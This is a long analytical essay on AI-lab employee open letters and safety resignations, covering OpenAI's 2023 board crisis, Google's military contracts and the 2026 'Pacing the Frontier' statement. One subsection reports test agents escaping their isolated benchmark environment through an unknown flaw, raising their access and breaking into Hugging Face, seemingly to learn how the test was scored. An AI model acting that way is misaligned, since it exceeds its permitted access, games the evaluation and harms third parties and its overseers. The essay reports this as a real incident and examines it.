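The explanation best supported by sworn testimony is that staff feared OpenAI would collapse. Murati testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had concluded that Altman should go, written the case for removing him and voted for it, but he still signed the letter threatening to leave. He called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt that the company would be destroyed without it (Observer). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep the company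 from disintegrating. None of the three testified that they simply had confidence in Altman. But they are only three of the more than 700 people who signed, and the lawyers called them because of what they knew about the dispute, so their testimony can't be taken to represent the rest.

Employees' fear that OpenAI would collapse partly created the danger. The company had a successful product and rich investors, and it was at risk of collapsing within a week mainly because its staff might leave. An employee who could have worked under either Altman or Shear would see colleagues preparing to go and conclude that staying was becoming worthless. Signing the letter was the quickest way to prevent that. Each new signature made signing safer, as in the threshold model, but also made failure worse for everyone.

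The signatories put anger at the process first among their motives. They objected to the secrecy, the lack of evidence, Murati's replacement and what they called bad faith in the negotiations. People outside the company had the same complaint. Nadella testified that he never got clarity about the supposed lack of candour, and he called the directors' conduct "amateur city" (WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). But anger at the process can't be the whole explanation. Somebody who objected only to an unexplained dismissal could have asked the board to publish its reasons, or waited for the investigation that Shear had promised. The signatories asked for neither in their letter, and wanted Altman back whatever the reasons turned out to be.

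Employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, they had been about to sell shares to a group of investors led by Thrive, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, according to The Information. Spread evenly over 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although real holdings were surely very uneven and some of the sellers were former employees or investors. On the Saturday after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell said they expected the deal to fail or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. It closed in February 2024, later than planned, at the $86 billion valuation (Gulf News).

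The timing gave employees a strong reason to want whichever leader the investors supported, which was Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. The sale can't explain every signature. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his equity that weekend, although he had a great deal to lose. His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. A move to Microsoft might not have ruined employees financially. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, guessed that long-serving staff would receive packages of more than $10 million there, but many employees evidently doubted that Microsoft would fully compensate them.

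Some employees felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech, which drew on the same Business Insider report. The Irish Times reported that staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Even without direct pressure, signing was the safer choice. If Altman came back, employees who hadn't signed would be working for a chief executive they had publicly declined to support. If he didn't, the company might soon be empty, and they would get no gratitude for having held out. This became more obvious as the list grew, so the last 242 signatures, added after the first public count of 505, are weaker evidence of what people believed than the early ones. However, even the first signatories could see that several executives were among them.

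Twenty-three employees had not signed by Monday night. They may have supported the board, disliked petitions or been on holiday. There seems to be no public account of who they all were or how they fared afterwards, so people outside the company cannot tell whether the fear of not signing was justified.

Loyalty to Altman is the most visible motive, but it is one of the hardest to measure. Many employees, including Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Altman had been generous to early staff. He testified that in the company's early days he gave employees part of his own interest in it, worth several times the $3.75 million he had contributed to the nonprofit (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). But the slogan praised the staff and did not mention him. Murati also complained about him under oath, so public solidarity is weak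 evidence of personal trust.

At least one person signed out of concern for safety. Campbell told the jury that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety, according to a court report carried by SarkariForms. She was comparing Altman's return with a mass move to Microsoft, and does not seem to have thought it likely that OpenAI would carry on quietly under Shear. If she was right, a safety-minded employee could sign a letter against the board for the sake of the mission the board was supposed to guard. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she may have wanted to explain away a signature that fit poorly with the rest of her evidence. But she also told the jury that Musk's own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety, which did not help the side that had called her. It is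 unknown how many others reasoned as she did.

### A defeat for oversight or the correction of a mistake?

People who think the letter defeated safety oversight point to the board's purpose. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she was cautiously optimistic and believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". The directors tried to remove a chief executive they no longer believed, and within five days the staff, the investors and Microsoft had reversed the decision and replaced most of the directors. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible members of the new board and rejected at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined. He described this as making suggestions and denied demanding Altman's return (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Even so, OpenAI's largest investor had a say in who would supervise the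 company.

Altman's dismissal was about trust, but it also bore on safety, because the directors couldn't judge whether his products were safe if he gave them unreliable information. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. The usual reply is that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. Toner herself wrote, after stepping down, that the board had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work and had acted to protect its ability to supervise the company, and Lightcap's memo made a similar point. This reply is weak because supervising the company includes overseeing safety.

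The evidence in Sutskever's memo, as he presented it to the board, was not strong enough to justify firing Altman. He conceded in his deposition that much of it came from Murati and that he had not thought to ask the other people involved. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had skipped the safety review of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model and falsely told colleagues that none was needed. Sutskever had written about this in his memo, but he admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

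He also called the process rushed, described his fellow directors as inexperienced and said that they had received poor legal advice. This supports the view that the staff corrected a badly executed decision, but it doesn't show that the decision itself was wrong. The employees had not seen the memo, so they couldn't judge whether Altman had misled the board, and their demands went well beyond the fault they could prove. The process could also have been corrected with better evidence, a named successor and a warning to Microsoft. Taylor and Summers later hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal, and Altman kept his job, but by then the directors who had accused him were gone.

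Later events give some support to the first view. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future systems under human control, and at the end of that year it disbanded Campbell's own team, which worked on preparing for advanced AI. The old board might not have prevented these closures, however. Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, told the jury that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But he sits on the board whose record was in question, and the number of safety staff does not measure their influence.

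Whether the letter defeated the board's oversight depends on how many staff would really have left. If most would have, the directors had already lost control by Monday, and refusing would have left the nonprofit supervising an almost empty company while its former researchers worked elsewhere. If most were bluffing, the board gave up authority it could have kept. Judging by the evidence, enough people would probably have left to damage OpenAI badly, though far fewer than had signed. A better-prepared board might have survived those departures.

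No court has decided whether Altman misled his directors. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the directors, and he blamed misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). Musk said he would appeal.

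## When do open letters by staff change company decisions?

In November 2023, a staff letter got Sam Altman reinstated at OpenAI within two days. About 97% of employees had signed it, and Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff. Most staff letters are signed by a small share of the workforce, without a job offer from another company. Google employees got the company to drop a military contract in 2018 but couldn't stop it from signing another in 2026.

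Some open letters do not ask the company for a decision. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote theirs to answer the allegations against them. When a letter does ask for a decision, outsiders can compare the request with what the company did next.

### Project Maven

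In 2018, Google employees signed an open letter opposing the company's partnership with the Pentagon on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones to help choose targets. Several employees resigned in protest. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract. The article gives the number of signatures as "hundreds" in one place and "thousands" in another; thousands is the usual figure.

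The dispute with employees also led Google to publish AI principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. For some years afterwards, it was wary of any defence work.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google removed it from its public website in February 2025, when it revised the principles. Google had written the principles itself and had made no enforceable promise to keep them, so it was free to drop the pledge. To preserve the pledge, employees would have needed to keep enough leverage to deter Google from dropping it.

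Open letters by staff were probably less effective by 2025. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had learned from the protest and closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which made organising harder. She also thought layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining position. Nolan left years ago and is a critic of the company, but a current researcher at Google DeepMind made a similar point about shrinking headcounts.

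### Former staff and the attorneys general

People who have left a company can't threaten to resign, so they need someone with power over the company to act. Former OpenAI employees have signed open letters, including the 2024 Right to Warn letter on protection for staff who raise concerns. In April 2025, nine former employees joined a group of more than 30 people who wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's planned restructuring. The group also included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

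OpenAI's restructuring plan would have freed its business from the nonprofit's control. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that the former employees who signed the letter wanted the attorneys general to halt the plan, demand more transparency and make sure that the nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI needed both officials' approval. It also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, so even a delay could have cost it some of that money. The company replied that the nonprofit would be "strengthened".

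The signatories didn't stop the restructuring, but the nonprofit kept control, including the power to halt a model's release. This was the protection the signatories cared about most.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter. OpenAI's negotiations with the two attorneys general took nearly a year and ended in October 2025, so they must have begun before the letter arrived. Two weeks before the letter, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had asked California's attorney general to intervene. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same issue, and twelve former employees had asked the court for permission to submit arguments in his case. The coalition focused on whether the nonprofit would receive a fair price for its assets, while the letter was about who would control the company. The final terms dealt with control in some detail, which is modest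 evidence that the letter's argument mattered.

These terms should also be harder to undo than Google's principles, which were a pledge to the public, because OpenAI made its commitments to state officials who can take it to court.

### Military contracts in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then dropped Anthropic, labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

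As that dispute neared a crisis, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

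The letter was therefore partly an attempt to solve a coordination problem of the kind Granovetter described. Employees who would refuse military work only if rivals' staff did too could see from the list how many had signed. The organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company or political group, verified each signature but let people remain anonymous. On 26 February the letter had just over 200 signatures, about four-fifths of them from Google. When Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the letter had more than 450 signatories, about half of them named. Fortune (2026) reported that the total was close to 900 by 10 March.

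Anonymity makes signing safer, but it also weakens any threat to quit, because management can't tell which researchers it might lose. Over 100 Google AI employees wrote directly to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They asked for the same two limits, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract on 27 February, a day after that first count. Hours earlier, Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI published some of the terms, but many outside observers doubted they would prevent mass surveillance. Gold (2026), in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, described employees who respected Anthropic for its stand and thought OpenAI had rushed. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, asked for independent lawyers to examine the contract's wording.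 At least one senior employee, head of hardware and robotics Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the dispute.

On 2 March, three days after the deal, Altman announced new wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the text, which prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The mention of bought data mattered because US authorities may lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, according to legal experts who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its models. Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

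OpenAI made a real but narrow concession. The additions covered only surveillance, although the letter had also asked for limits on autonomous weapons. OpenAI's existing terms barred the models from directing such weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the additions may also allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else. Wang reposted some legal analyses that supported OpenAI's reading and others that called the wording weak. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses weaken the new ones.

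The change can't be credited to the staff letter alone, because customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and much of the criticism came from outside the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the change to a "widespread backlash". The change may also have been easy for OpenAI to make, because the Pentagon said it already agreed that it should not use the models for domestic surveillance, and OpenAI was asking it to put that in writing.

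Google's employees made a much larger demand in April, when more than 600 of them, many from DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on classified networks, so no list of forbidden uses would be enough. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quoted their worry that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

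Google signed anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Its contract allows the models to be used for "any lawful purpose". The contract lists surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses the models are "not intended for", but experts told Fortune that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful government uses. He found that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee about surveillance that Google's lacked.

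By early May, about a thousand people had signed the letter, or around 0.5% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The percentage would be much higher among the people who build Google's models, but nobody has published it. According to the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune, many employees did not know about the contract or the letter because Google had never clearly announced the negotiations or the deal internally. A few people did more than sign, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The contract was still in place when she resigned.

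Google's leaders had less reason to give in to staff in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was following the industry. It could also cite what had happened to Anthropic to argue that refusing carried legal and commercial risks.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they made a request of the US government but asked nothing of their employers.

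The statement's signatories say that leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, AI systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. In their view, governments, companies and society may then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

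The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They left open what the tools for doing so would be. In principle, these could include ways to measure how fast a rival is progressing, or agreements about what to do when progress passes some level. The headline of CNN's report, which described a call for a slowdown, overstates the request.

The statement itself gives the reason for addressing a government. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explained the commercial side, writing that when a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win its customers, investors and researchers. She noted that OpenAI's safety rules allow the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

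The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,224 a day later. It included some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its co-founders
- Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
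- Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind

The number of signatories was large for a staff letter but small relative to the companies' workforces. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz that strongly supports the statement, reprints a tally based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn counts are rough, but the order is probably right. Mowshowitz also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

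#### The attack on Hugging Face

The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, set up to refuse fewer requests, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw in one of its components, gave themselves higher access rights and reached a machine with an internet connection.

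OpenAI said the models were extremely focused on solving the benchmark and went to Hugging Face because the solutions might be stored there, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached a slightly different view. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

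The Hugging Face incident gave readers a concrete example of developers losing control of their own systems, though the statement does not mention it. The incident may also have made company leaders more willing to agree. On the day the statement appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, and he linked this to the questions the incident had raised.

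#### What the signatories agreed on

An early version of the page included personal comments from 76 signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

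John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know others share their view. If five companies would each slow down provided the others did, but each believes the others would refuse, none will raise the subject. A public list of names makes that belief harder to hold. Schulman went further than the statement, saying he wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

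Mowshowitz admired the letter's wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether the time to act had come. This flexibility helps explain how so many senior people could sign. It also makes the number of signatures poor evidence of support for any particular measure, since Gao and Sawyer would probably vote differently on most of them.

#### What happened afterwards

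OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research on self-improving AI systems, published the month before, supported a similar conclusion. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

In September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rollout of increasingly powerful systems, and leaders of other large companies supported him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He later wrote a second essay setting out principles for legislation. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, *AI #196* reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better.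 OpenAI urged other companies to publish their figures and proposed using them as a measure for pacing. OpenAI's effort is the clearest example so far of work on the tools that the signatories wanted.

It is hard to trace any government action to the statement. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), the US government still relied in November on a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, and had imposed no industry-wide requirement.

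Even the companies' actions are weak evidence of employee influence, because Amodei had signed the statement himself and Anthropic had made a similar argument a month earlier. The statement may have encouraged leaders to say more in public, or they may have been about to do so anyway.

### Why some letters worked

Four things seem to have helped staff letters change company decisions: the demand was specific, the company could agree to it without giving up much, the staff backed it with a threat, and leaders already wanted something similar. The table compares the letters on the last three.

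| Letter | Cost of agreeing | Threat behind it | Leaders' existing view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | One contract | Resignations, with more possible | Against | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI, Altman's return (2023) | Directors' seats | Departure of most staff | Board against; executives and investors in favour | Altman returned |
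| OpenAI restructuring (2025) | Less freedom from the nonprofit | Attorneys general could refuse approval | Against | Nonprofit kept control; restructuring went ahead |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | A Pentagon contract, perhaps retaliation | Few open threats to leave | Altman publicly in favour | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance |
| Google, classified work (2026) | As above | Few open threats to leave | Against | Google signed |
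| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | Almost nothing | None | Largely in favour | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Whether a company should concede depends on both the cost of agreeing and the size of the threat, as in the model by Clark, Golder and Golder. Suppose each researcher who leaves costs a company $5 million and dropping a contract costs $50 million. The company should concede if it expects more than ten people to leave. If dropping the contract would also provoke the government into a ban costing $2 billion, it would take more than 400 departures. These invented figures show how a protest of the same strength could succeed at Google in 2018 and fail in 2026.

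OpenAI's change to its Pentagon contract fits this pattern, since the company gave up little by changing the wording and the criticism was damaging. An episode without a letter fits it too. In May 2026 OpenAI employees pressed the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on US elections). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated $25 million to the group. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the group, a much smaller concession than ending the relationship. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the post pleased employees, but one of the group's operatives has described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

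A specific demand lets everyone see whether the company has complied, but the Google letter of April 2026 failed even though its demand was as specific as any. Specific demands can also put off potential signatories. Sawyer would probably not have signed Pacing the Frontier if it had named a limit on training, and perhaps neither would some of the executives whose names drew attention to it.

When leaders already agree with a letter, they are likely to respond favourably, but their agreement is the least useful sign that the letter worked, because the company might have acted the same way without it. In these six cases, leaders reversed a position they wanted to keep only when employees, or officials with power over the company, could seriously harm the company if leaders refused. The possible exception is OpenAI's added wording, where much of the pressure came from customers and outside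 critics.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors, and all six letters became public. Successful private letters may be missing from the sample, because executives who gave way to one and employees who hope to write another both have good reason to keep quiet about it.

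## What do resignations over safety achieve?

Researchers who resign over safety seldom get their employer to reverse a decision, but their departures have had larger effects outside the company. One group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's closest rivals. A researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic wrote a farewell message that more than 100 million people saw.

Some people leave quietly, some explain their reasons in public, and some go together to found or join a competitor.

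### Leaving quietly

When an employee leaves without giving reasons, the company loses that person's work, but its managers may never learn what was wrong. They can attribute the departure to pay or tiredness. Outsiders learn even less, and since SignalFire and Zeki don't record why people change jobs, nobody knows how many have left over safety.

Even a very senior person can leave without the public learning much. Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Sam Altman. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places his resignation amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. But Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence in the company, and he gave his own detailed account of his complaints only under oath, more than a year later.

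Former managers may still take calls from an employee who resigns quietly, and other employers won't see that person as a troublemaker. Quiet exits can also put pressure on a company if several members of one team leave within a few weeks and the executives correctly guess why.

### Leaving to found a rival

Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and several colleagues left at the end of 2020. They founded Anthropic in 2021. He said they had been among the first to recognise that AI systems improve across the board when developers train them with more computing power and data. Anyone who believes this has reason to expect that somebody will build very powerful AI, no matter who resigns.

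Amodei has said that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders' sincerity, and that he had no technical disagreement with them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he saw that top leaders made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and model releases, even though he ran the company's most important project. In Hirschman's terms, he had plenty of voice but concluded that it wasn't enough. By founding Anthropic, he and his colleagues gained the formal control they had lacked as employees.

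Amodei defends the decision with what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry if it also succeeds commercially. Other developers can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its practices to attract the best staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

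By Amodei's account, candidates who turn a company down can influence it by saying why, but he is describing his own recruitment strategy and gives no figures. A clearer example came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Critics reply that the founders of Anthropic also created another competitor. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi) reads an earlier essay by Amodei as a commitment to racing towards superintelligence because others would go ahead regardless. Jeremy Howard made a narrower objection, reproduced in Willison (2026). He argued that if the company with the best model wanted to slow AI that improves itself, it could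 stop using that model for frontier research while giving everyone else access, but that Anthropic did the opposite. Howard does not want such research to slow down, and his complaint is that Anthropic was inconsistent.

It is unclear how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judged in September 2026 that the two companies dominate progress at the frontier. If so, Anthropic's founders gave OpenAI its strongest rival, which probably had more than a small effect on the pace, even though Google and Meta would have competed with OpenAI anyway.

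The departure also changed OpenAI, because the people who left to found Anthropic were not there in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and needed support from staff. We can't know whether they would have supported the board, or whether enough of them would have stayed until then. But the directors could discuss a merger with Anthropic that week only because they had left.

Anthropic has probably improved safety practices in the AI industry and sped up the industry's work. People who expect powerful AI to arrive soon whatever happens tend to care more about the safety improvements, while those who think a slower race was possible tend to care more about the acceleration.

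### Leaving in public

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. A year later Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

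OpenAI disbanded the team that month, so the resignation did not save the research programme. It may have made the team easier to close, since both its leaders had gone. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026 and wrote of a world in peril. He was worried about AI but also about "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reported that he planned to study poetry. He asked for nothing that Anthropic could have agreed to. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week and objected in a newspaper essay to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a specific product decision that OpenAI could have reversed. Neither company appears to have changed course in response.

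#### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation was the most visible by far. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. In a seven-post thread on X, he wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon posted the thread at 8:04 pm Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, according to amuse's *Follow the Power*. The Associated Press report in ABC13 Houston, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), also gives Tuesday. The copy of the post in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* is dated Wednesday 9 September because it was already past three in the morning in Istanbul. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday, which looks like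 a mistake.

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it, but believed that no other company would act responsibly and that they therefore had to develop powerful AI first. He called this a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic on essentially the same argument.

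A former Anthropic employee told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He did not reveal any hidden incident or document. He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This makes his warning more believable, because someone who wanted to talk up the company's value would have waited for the shares to vest. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

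The warning was unusual because colleagues who had not resigned supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within 90 minutes that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

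Hubinger's estimate was not especially new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. But most people had never heard such a figure from someone still building the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it.

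By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Leike's had drawn about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million, although all three had given similar warnings. Besides the support from colleagues, observers have suggested several reasons for the difference:

- **Earlier events.** Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's result on a famous mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, had already made people more worried about AI.
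- **Public hostility to data centres.** Lichtenberg points out that American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon reached an audience that already disliked the industry.
- **Preparation.** The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and amuse notes that people at organisations campaigning for AI regulation shared the thread within 15 minutes.

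Because of the preparation, some people, including the White House adviser David Sacks, have treated the resignation as a campaign. Lambert also thinks Coxon probably asked advocates to share the thread, but he calls this normal practice and doubts that anyone expected it to spread so widely. Campaigners could have helped the thread reach its first readers, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's own researchers agreed with it.

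Politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo he had started before Coxon resigned. The number of views is poor evidence that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

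#### Chughtai and Robinson

Bilal Chughtai announced on 14 September that he had resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety and alignment. He warned that AI could kill everyone and called on companies to end their "manic race", Asianet Newsable reported. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, so the announcement can't have prompted that endorsement.

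David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of its safety rules and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He complained more about everyday safety practice than about extinction. In passages that thezvi reprints, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and plan as carefully as nuclear plants and airports do. He also wanted new science, before companies build much more capable systems, to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

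OpenAI could adopt many of Robinson's remedies by itself, but no single company could carry out the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon thought might be necessary. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz also supported Robinson but thought his remedies were too weak for superintelligence. It is too soon to tell whether OpenAI will adopt the remedies.

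### Did Coxon cause the September calls to slow down?

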